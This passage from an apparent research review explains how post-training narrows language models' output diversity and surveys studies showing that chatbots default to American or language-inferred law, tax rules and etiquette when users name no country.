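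To counter this narrowing, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A prompt for one joke gets the most typical joke, but when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a set of jokes with a spread of probabilities that can come close to the distribution the base model learned. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

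The paper's most relevant test for conventions asked for US states. Direct requests kept producing the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open training corpus. Asking for probabilities on the tax question could show a user in Mumbai that other dates exist. The model would still rank the dates by how often they appear in text, which is little evidence of where the user lives.

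### Asking for 70/30 and getting 100/0

Chaemin Jang, Jihee Kim and Dongman Lee tested narrowing more directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by telling models how often to give each answer. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction affected which answer the model gave but didn't make it vary its answers.

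A request for a three-way split of 50, 30 and 20 percent, similar to the tax shares, produced roughly 98, 2 and 1 percent. Raising the temperature wouldn't have fixed the 70/30 case. The model preferred A so strongly that restoring the right split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues compared models using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. Always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives 0.3. They averaged this distance over five targets, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, for three base models and their post-trained versions. After post-training, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and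 from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama was an exception to those averages on the 70/30 target itself, where post-training brought it much closer, from 0.15 to 0.02. All three base models failed on the two more complicated five-way targets.

For OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, the distance grew each time:

| OLMo-2 7B after | Mean distance from the requested shares |
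|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| Supervised tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| DPO on preferences | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Supervised tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and the last stage added 0.03. Each stage starts from the previous one, so the table doesn't show what DPO would have done to a model without supervised tuning.

More training doesn't by itself cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of tokens of extra pretraining, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the weight change from post-training they applied to a model, while keeping the prompt the same. The distance generally rose as they applied more of the change, and kept rising when they went 25% beyond the released model. This helps rule out prompt format as the explanation for the main comparison,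 where the base models saw three worked examples and the post-trained models did not.

The same models could describe the target shares but failed to sample answers in those proportions. When GPT-4o wrote a list of 20 answers or gave the probabilities as numbers, its average distance from the target was 0.03. When it was asked for one answer at a time, the distance was at least 0.43 for all eight prompts, including one that showed the model its own past results and one that guided it through a sampling procedure.

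A harder test than describing a split stated in the prompt used 100 questions from American opinion surveys without supplying the results. When GPT-4o was asked for the distribution of answers in a single call, its estimates were an average distance of 0.22 from the real survey. When it answered as 100 different people, one at a time, the average distance was 0.46. A single answer can therefore leave out much of what the model has learned about the alternatives.

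The comparisons between base and post-trained versions cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also ran the 70/30 request on five other post-trained models, some of them newer and much larger. GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77% of the time, close to the requested 70%, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 83% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave theirs 99% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 100% of the time. The narrowing isn't the same in every recent model.

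### Similar answers within and between models

Outside experiments, people seldom ask for a 70/30 split. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a product description or a motto, and report detailed results for 25. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, at temperature 1. They then converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, where 1 is the maximum.

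In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

Those numbers partly reflect the shared prompt, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human responses to the same prompts, which would show how much variety to expect.

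Schaeffer and colleagues also revisited the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described the responses as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the new sample of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, while the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a candle or a glacier. In a larger set of the original study's responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Raising probabilities to a power would produce roughly this pattern of one dominant answer and a long tail of alternatives. The pattern also means that the models can still produce the alternatives, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt increased diversity.

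A model's rarer choices are easier to see in a very large sample. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open-weight models wrote 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of a model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poetry. Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words across its poems.

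Some words were also common in only one model's poems. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on the model's size, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Similarly, GPT-4.1 kept naming Brazil, while GPT-5 mostly named Japan. Narrowing doesn't have to lead every model to the same default. Matthews and Hamilton tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show how much of the repetition was already there after pretraining.

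### Supervised tuning and other causes

Models also narrow their choices at training stages where nobody compares answers, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B-v0.3 had one of the larger increases in Jang and colleagues' test, though its developers describe its post-training as supervised tuning without RLHF.

Supervised tuning, like pretraining, teaches a model to match how often each answer appears in the text it sees. This spreads the model's probabilities out in pretraining, but can narrow them in tuning if the examples are less varied. If the example answers always give 31 December when no country is named, the best-fitting probability for that date is 100%, whatever the base model had learned. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that tuning pulls models towards example data with much less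 variety than the pretraining text.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best evidence on where in training variety disappears. It tracks three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the same base model across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. The Think version learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of examples. RL-Zero skipped both supervised tuning and DPO. The table shows how much diversity, measured with embeddings, changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

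| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two models that went through supervised tuning ended with similar diversity but lost it at different stages. Think lost much of its diversity early, leaving little for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this early drop to the narrow source of its training examples. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the diversity back. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

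Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. When only correct answers are counted, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one of the coding tests. In the tax example, the model would improve by losing an invented date but not by losing the Indian one.

RL-Zero's 93% suggests that optimising a reward needn't narrow a model much, but it can, even without human raters. Dymetman analyses rewards from a program that marks each answer as valid or invalid. If all three tax dates count as valid, a model that always gives 31 December scores as well as one that varies its answers, so the reward doesn't favour keeping the variety.

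In the ideal case, a small KL penalty preserves the base model's shares, as in the calculation with equal rewards. But a real model usually can't match the ideal probabilities exactly. Dymetman argues that as the penalty gets weaker, avoiding invalid answers matters more than keeping the right shares. Training may then favour a model that gives only a few safe answers over one that has nearly the right shares but occasionally gives an invalid answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximising average reward causes this collapse by itself, even with careful tuning.

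These causes could all operate together. A model might lose most of its variety in supervised tuning, and preference training could then narrow what remains. In that case, the power formula would start from the tuned model's shares, which may already differ from those in the pretraining text.

Narrowing is also not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two model answers to the same prompt match, divided by how often two human answers do. The ideal ratio is 1. For comparison, cubing the tax shares would raise the ratio from 1 to about 1.7.

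On survey questions, three of the four small models tested started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the study measured how similar two solutions were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further supervised tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. Tuning reproduces the spread of its examples, whether narrow or broad. For conventions, it therefore matters who wrote the example answers and whether they had a particular country in mind.

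### From random choices to conventions

Most of this evidence concerns random choices, opinions and creative text, so it doesn't directly show how post-training affects answers that depend on a convention, such as those about law or manners. One exception is Nayeem and Rafiei's spelling comparison, in which the preference for American forms was stronger after post-training in all five pairs of models.

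Dierking and colleagues come closest to studying social conventions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. With supervised tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family when the training had covered neither topic.

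The models also increasingly gave the trained answer even when a prompt explicitly asked for the other side's. This was mainly because they had stopped recognising which answer matched the request, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. If something similar happened with tax years, a prompt that names India might no longer get the Indian date. But these experiments were deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims and sources of data.

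The tax question also differs from a request for a metaphor because its answers aren't equally good for any one user. A rater in Ohio who sees "5 April" may mark it as wrong. The main part of the reward would then differ between answers, and that difference could easily matter more than a taste for familiar text. None of these studies measured how raters judge an answer that follows another country's convention when the prompt names no country.

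Raters might also prefer a response that doesn't pick a single date. Suppose 75% of them preferred a list of four countries to a bare "31 December". With $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of the list over the bare date by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the model would almost always give a list, even if the base model seldom wrote one. The same arithmetic applies to a clarifying question, or to a general answer telling the user to check with the tax office. Mode collapse makes a model keep giving the same kind of response, but that could be any of the five responses to the tax question. Identifying which one requires testing the model on questions whose answers change with the locale, ideally alongside its base model.

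## Which country's law the model assumes

Law suits this kind of test because the rules differ by country and are usually written down. Most countries have something that fits the phrase "unemployment insurance and its coverage", but who qualifies, and for how long, depends on where a person lives. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts like this, on subjects such as income tax, minimum wages, pensions and criminal investigations. They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, so the language of the prompt was almost the only clue to the country.

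### English and Chinese prompts

Every prompt had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. Four of the models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models). Each model answered each prompt under three system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. One added no instruction, one asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and one told the model to give a single best response.

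That made 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator read all of them and labelled each with the country whose rules it used, or as a comparison of several countries, or as general. A second person labelled 150 of the answers independently and agreed on 83% of them. Pooling the seven models gives these shares:

| Instruction | Prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | General |
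|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None added | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Be helpful and concise | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Be helpful and concise | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Give one answer | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When instructed to give one answer, the models used American rules for 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of Chinese prompts. But few people give an assistant that instruction, and without it nearly three quarters of the English answers either compared countries or were general. An English speaker in Leeds who asked one of these models about unemployment insurance would probably not have received American rules alone.

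With the Chinese prompts, by contrast, about half of the answers used Chinese rules even with no added instruction. Demanding one answer hardly changed the overall share, because it raised the share from 43% to 59% for the American models and lowered it from 62% to 46% for the Chinese ones.

Instructing models to give one answer strongly affected whether they picked a country for English prompts, but had little effect on which country they picked. Among the English answers that used a single jurisdiction's rules, 83% used American rules without the instruction and 82% with it.

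The developer's home country mattered little. Across all three conditions, the American models used US rules for 43% of English prompts, and the Chinese models did so for 39%. For Chinese prompts, the American models used Chinese rules in 49% of answers and the Chinese models in 51%. Individual models varied more. GPT-5.4 used US rules for 25% of English prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54%. Under each condition, all seven models used US rules more often when prompted in English, and Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese.

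These labels record which country's rules an answer used, but not whether it named the country. An answer that opens with "In the United States" gets the same label as one that just mentions the IRS, so the shares combine stated and unstated assumptions. The study also has no separate label for clarifying questions, so it can't show how often the models asked them.

### Language as a stand-in for jurisdiction

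Wang and Suresh report an association in the products that people actually use, and don't claim that language alone causes the difference. Training text, post-training feedback, the wording of the translations and hidden instructions from the provider could all contribute, and the study can't separate them. They also caution that short noun phrases are not a representative sample of the questions people ask, and that they tested only two languages.

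Some details in the prompts could have made answers based on Chinese or American law slightly more likely. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and two of the English versions use the American spelling "labor". However, the pattern held when the researchers left out any one subject area.

Language is a reasonable clue to which country's law applies, since someone who writes in Chinese is much more likely to live under Chinese law than someone who writes in English. But it predictably fails for people such as immigrants and international students who write in the language they find easiest. A Chinese student in Berlin who asks in Chinese about public health insurance needs the German rules, and is probably less able than a German to notice that an answer describes another system. Such people may also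 make up a larger share of an assistant's Chinese-speaking users than of Chinese speakers generally, especially if the developer doesn't offer the product in mainland China.

For these reasons, Wang and Suresh recommend treating language as only a weak signal of location, and either asking where the user is or stating which country the answer covers.

Many languages don't identify a single country. French, for example, is an official language in 29. Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test of this problem called LocQA, which has 44 questions in 12 languages on facts such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the start of the fiscal year. Annotators answered each question for 49 locales, producing 2,156 answers. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The researchers asked 32 models the questions without naming a country.

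### American answers in other languages

The test's main measure is how often American answers turn up in the 11 languages other than English. Counting them isn't enough, because the local answer may be the same. The legal drinking age in Indonesia is 21, for example, as it is in the United States. The measure therefore subtracts the overlap that one would expect anyway:

$$B_{US}=P_{\text{obs}}-P_{\text{exp}}$$

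$P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the American answer. $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the average share of the language's locales for which that answer is correct.

Suppose a hypothetical language is spoken in two countries, and a model is asked four legal questions in it. Both countries share the American answer to the first question, only one shares it on the second, and neither shares it on the other two. The expected share of American answers is $(1+0.5+0+0)/4$, or 37.5%. If the model's replies include the American answer to three of the four questions, the observed share is 75%, and the bias is the difference, 0.375.

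Across the 32 models, American answers appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, an average bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

A reply counts towards the 50% if it offers the American answer anywhere, even as one item in a list. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore also sorted the replies by type:

| Type | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
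| Intrusion: the local answer with the American one added | A question in Korean about the international dialling code gets the codes for South Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection: out of several valid answers, the one that matches the US | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain | 8.7% |
| Erasure: the American answer in place of the local one | A question in French about when the constitution was signed gets 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
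| Framing: an explicit comparison with the US | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets a comparison with English | 1.4% |

Most of the other American answers happened to be correct, as with the Indonesian drinking age. Someone in Seoul loses little when a reply adds the American dialling code to the Korean one. Selection and erasure are more serious because they can leave a person with only the wrong country's answer. Together they account for about 15% of replies, so the 50% figure overstates the practical problem.

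Vague replies also make the bias scores harder to interpret. The AI model that graded the replies classified 18% as containing neither a valid local answer nor the American one. These included refusals and hedged replies with no definite answer. A model that often replies this way gets a lower bias score without being more accurate about other countries. Still, the models' ranking stayed similar when the researchers excluded these replies, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

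Many of LocQA's legal questions, such as those on the drinking age, parental leave and turning right at a red light, belong to its "State and Country" group, which had the highest bias of the five subject areas, at 0.30. The "Law" group had the lowest, at 0.05, but this is weak evidence that legal questions are less prone to bias. The group has just three questions, on fines for jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray. Two of them are yes-or-no questions, and the American answer was expected to be right 54% of the time, which leaves the measure little room to detect a bias.

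### Large and small countries

A separate measure shows which countries a model favours among those that share a language. It divides a country's share of the model's answers by that country's share of the correct answers in the test. A score of 1 is neutral, and a lower score means the model gives that country's answers less often than it would if it treated all the countries alike.

In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. In English, the United States scored higher than Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Users in Australia who write in English therefore have much the same problem as users in Honduras who write in Spanish.

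Scores rose slowly with the number of speakers in a country. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fitted the data best, with scores rising by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. On that curve, a country with 100 million speakers scores only about 0.38 more than a country with 1 million, although it has a hundred times as many people who might be asking.

The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries, leaving much of it unexplained, and the number itself explained only 14%. The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the most populous French-speaking countries, scored below 1, while France scored above 1. The amount of text about each country could explain some of the difference, but the study compared the scores with populations, not with counts of training text. It therefore supports the idea that models favour prominent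 countries, but doesn't show that they follow the majority convention in their training data.

Treating countries neutrally isn't necessarily best for users, either. A model with a score of 1 gives Honduras as much weight as Mexico, even if most of the people asking live in Mexico.

### Why tuned models give more American answers

Training after the first stage also contributes to the American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, giving both the same three worked examples on neutral subjects such as arithmetic. In every model family, the post-trained versions had a higher US bias. They also tended to spread their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language.

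The researchers attribute both changes to post-trained models giving more valid answers per question. The models with the largest increase in answers also had the largest increase in US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between longer lists and more even coverage was weaker, at 0.47, and could be due to chance.

Part of this follows from how the measure works. Suppose a base model answers the Korean question about dialling codes with +82, and its post-trained version answers with +82, +1 and +81. The measured bias increases because the American code now appears, although the person in Seoul still gets the right code. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", which may overstate the harm to that person.

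However, the measure doesn't explain why the extra country is so often the United States. A list drawn at random from nearly two hundred countries would seldom include it. Post-training seems to add options without making the choice of options less lopsided.

These longer lists do not rule out mode collapse, which concerns how much the replies differ when people repeat a question. A model could give the same three codes, for South Korea, the United States and Japan, in each of 200 replies. LocQA collected only one reply per question in each language, so it measures the length of the list but not how much the list changes between replies.

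Preference training could produce this pattern if raters tend to prefer lists, and the same few countries could fill every list.

A model that lists several countries' rules can still have a strong default. With no added instruction, 46% of the answers to English prompts in Wang and Suresh's study compared several countries. When the models had to give one answer, fewer than 1% did so, and the share using American rules tripled. A developer who asks for short answers to fit a phone screen might unintentionally cause a similar shift, although in the study, asking only for concise answers did not increase the American share much.

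### Real questions and silent assumptions

Test prompts leave out context that real users often supply. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to English questions that real users had asked chatbots. An AI judge found that about 9% of the answers fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a jurisdiction.

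The overall rate of 9% is well below the 24% in Wang and Suresh's English prompts, but the questions are very different. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions in the collection are about law or the courts, and others, such as "Foods high in protein", have much the same answer everywhere. The rate could be much higher for questions about tax or employment.

Letting the models search the web didn't solve the problem. The share of answers with an American default was 13% with search and 9% without it, and only Gemini improved significantly. Search can provide current rules, but the user's country is still missing, so a search for "tax filing deadline" may return American pages.

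A Canadian test of the free version of ChatGPT used 72 prompts that named no country and ran each five times, for 360 responses. Most of the prompts concerned institutions, and the responses frequently assumed American laws, agencies and procedures without saying so.

Responses to another group of prompts, about values, consistently stressed community and publicly provided services, which would be familiar to Canadians. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported a similar result from another study, in which answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on subjects such as immigration and trust in government.

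A model can therefore express values that seem local and still describe a foreign tax office. According to the Canadian test, this matters because familiar values make users trust the answer and overlook its American rules. This is plausible, but a study of a chatbot's responses can't show what users notice or trust. Testing it would require giving Canadians answers with familiar values and answers with unfamiliar ones, then seeing which mistakes they catch.

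### When the user names the place

Models sometimes give the American answer even when the prompt names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" in front, and found that more accurate models had a larger share of wrong answers that contained the American one. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.64.

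As models improve, random mistakes seem to disappear faster than American ones, so American answers can make up a larger share of errors even as they become less common overall. For example, if a model gets 70% of answers right and a tenth of its errors are American, 3% of all its answers are American errors. If a better model gets 90% right and a fifth of its errors are American, the figure is 2%.

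Models also describe some places' laws more accurately than others'. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three models 100 everyday legal problems from a Reddit advice forum, covering housing, work, family, and crime and traffic. They set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Lawyers then compared the summary with the law.

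| City named in the prompt | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Some of the errors were also small, such as citing the subsection next to the right one. The order of the cities is still informative, because every city got the same problems and the prompt always named the place. The mistakes came from missing knowledge rather than from assuming the wrong country.

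Curran and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text about smaller jurisdictions. They point out that 39% of the summaries citing Australia's federal Fair Work Act had an error, compared with all 32 summaries citing the tenancy law of New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not test this explanation.

How each place organises its law may also matter. The models cited 62 different laws for Sydney and 78 for London, but only 37 for Los Angeles, because California puts much of its law into a few large codes. The models made fewer errors for London than for Sydney despite citing more laws, so the number of laws can't be the whole explanation. If the amount of text does matter, models are less likely to assume a small jurisdiction's law when nobody names a place, and also more likely to get that law wrong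 when asked about it directly.

The study also asked each question ten times and found that the most consistent answers were the least likely to be wrong. Consistency is not a reliable sign of accuracy when the question names no place, because ten identical answers could show only that the model has a strong default.

Newer models do much better on simpler legal tests. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about the laws of China, California and Germany for *CrossLex*. When a question named one of these jurisdictions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max each chose the right answer at least 97% of the time. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because a question was included only if three other AI models had agreed on its answer and legal source. The four models were much worse at citing sources, scoring between 46 and 61 on a scale where 100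 means a perfect match with the correct sources.

A list of the rules in several countries is only helpful if the assistant matches each rule to the right jurisdiction. In the task most relevant to this, the models had to match three jurisdictions to the correct legal conclusions from a set. Claude matched all three correctly for 87% of the questions and Qwen for 72%, but GPT-5.6 did so for only 44% and Gemini for 41%.

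The low scores may reflect trouble with the format of the task rather than ordinary confusion between countries. When GPT-5.6 and Gemini failed, they usually got all three jurisdictions wrong, whereas a model that swapped two would still get the third right. Claude's mistakes were more often partial, so its results are probably a better guide to how well a strong model keeps the three legal systems apart.

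### Harm from advice under the wrong law

Published evidence of harm is limited. Wang and Suresh cite two accounts from 2026. The magazine *CanadianSME* described accountants correcting AI-generated tax guidance that had applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Yerty warned in a guide to employment disputes in Britain that general chatbots use law from the wrong country, miss tribunal deadlines and produce weak or invalid submissions.

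Both accounts are credible because they describe the kind of mistake one would expect from the test results. As Wang and Suresh report them, though, the accounts don't establish how many people acted on such advice or how it harmed them. Wang and Suresh measured only what the models wrote, and they leave questions of reliance and harm to research with users.

Such harm would be hard to count. An accountant found the Canadian mistakes by checking the advice. Someone who files a tax return alone may not find out until the tax office writes, and a worker who never learns of a right to claim may never find out. Even people who discover the mistake may assume the chatbot got the law wrong, without realising that its answer was correct for another country.

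## Whose etiquette and whose safety standards the model assumes

Etiquette varies between countries, as law does, but no government publishes it, and people in the same town can disagree about it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a dinner guest should finish their food. In Egypt it is polite to leave a little, to show that the host provided plenty. Many British hosts would take an empty plate as a compliment and might think a guest who left food disliked it. A guest who follows advice meant for the wrong country could offend the host.

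### Judging manners with and without the rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) turns the Egyptian custom into a short test story. At a dinner party at his friend Tom's house, Michael empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to judge whether this was acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral. The full test has 2,633 stories covering 75 countries. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them using customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work that draws on interviews with people from many communities.

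The stories never mention a country. The researchers supply the context separately, in one of three forms:

| Context | What the model learns about Tom's dinner |
|---|---|
| Country | It takes place in Egypt |
| Country and value | It takes place in Egypt, and guests should appreciate the host's effort |
| Full rule | Guests should leave a small amount of food on the plate |

Comparing the three helps show why a model fails. If it fails when given the full rule, it has trouble applying a custom even when the prompt states it. If it succeeds with the rule but fails when given only the country, it either hasn't learned the Egyptian custom or isn't using it.

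In 2024, the best model scored below 82% when given the full rule, compared with about 96% for people. When given the country and value instead, models scored below 60% and people above 90%, though that human figure comes from a small check on stories about India, China and South Korea. Models did better on customs from English-speaking countries, and they recognised acceptable behaviour more reliably than unacceptable behaviour. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

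The design can't show whose etiquette a model assumes by default, because every story specifies a country, a value or a rule. Finding the default requires asking the same kind of question without that context.

### The default when nobody names a country

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) included that condition. The researchers used the Cultural Atlas to build 9,261 situations, again from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, the custom in Indonesia is to put it aside and open it later.

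Three open-weight models wrote advice for each situation, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the custom in the Atlas. The table shows how often it did.

| The prompt gives the situation and | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| the country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| the true custom | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| the country and the true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
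| the country and a false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When the prompt didn't mention a country, the advice matched the customs of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than it matched those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points, mostly because the advice for the other countries improved.

Arif and colleagues also looked for the default inside the models. A model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers just before the first word of the answer, with and without a country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the numbers the least, so a model given no country seems to start from a state close to the one it would have for the United States. The more a country's name changed the numbers, the more it tended to improve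 the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the 75 countries.

This is good evidence that language models default to American etiquette, at least when the models are fairly small and the prompts are in English. The researchers did not count customs in the training text, so the cause of this default remains untested.

Using the Cultural Atlas as the reference may exaggerate the practical harm. The Atlas exists to teach Australians about other cultures, so its profiles may dwell on customs that would surprise an Australian. If so, Anglophone advice is wrong more often in the test than it would be in a traveller's ordinary week.

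In the last row of the table, the prompt falsely stated that Indonesians open presents immediately. The models usually accepted this and gave worse advice than with no context at all. They still had the correct information. When the researchers stopped Llama from using the false sentence while it wrote, its share of good answers rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt named only the country. A user who names the country may therefore get worse advice by also mentioning a stereotype about it. Further training on examples with false customs raised the models' scores in this condition to 85–93%, including for countries left out of the training.

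### Customs within one country

Customs can vary within a country, so a model that assumes the right country may still assume the wrong custom. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people in India, five from each of five regions, about everyday customs. They recorded a regional custom when at least four of the five people gave equivalent answers. Every region had a custom for 132 questions, but all five regions shared the same one for only 52 of these (39%). For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

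Five people can't represent a region of hundreds of millions, and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Both probably make India look somewhat more divided than it is. Still, differences like the one between bangles and clothes are real enough to matter to someone buying a present.

To find which region the models assume by default, the researchers asked eight models 79 multiple-choice questions, 30 times each, without naming a region. Each option was the custom of one or more regions. An unbiased model would have chosen each region's customs about 20% of the time, but the models chose those of Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected, and those of the east and west less often than expected.

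Some of this could be a preference for widely shared customs, since Central and North India agreed with each other more than any other pair of regions did. But West India agreed with both nearly as often, and the models still underrepresented it. The study has no counts of training text, so it can't show whether people write most about the north and centre.

Naming the region didn't solve the problem either. When models had to write an answer for a particular region, only 13% to 21% of their answers were fully correct, though another 61% to 75% were partly correct. For example, a model might name the right kind of present but add others that people in that region don't usually give.

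### American text and Canadian opinions

Manners partly express values, and researchers can compare a model's values with those of different countries by giving it questions from opinion surveys. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, did this for eight models and eight countries using the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

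When the prompt named no country, the models' answers covered a much smaller part of the map than the eight countries did. Naming a country often brought a model closer to that country's real position, but the effect varied widely between countries and between models. A model could also move in the right direction and end up further away. For example, if it starts at 0 on some scale and the country is at 2, an answer at 5 overshoots and increases the distance from 2 to 3. Hinting at the country with a person's name worked less reliably than stating it.

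McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab in which models' answers were more often close to Canadian than to American opinion. The company had expected the models' starting position to be American, a reasonable expectation given where most of the leading developers are and how much American text the models learn from. It chose the ten questions from the World Values Survey on which Canadians and Americans differ most, and put them to versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. Each model answered as an American, as a Canadian and with no assigned identity.

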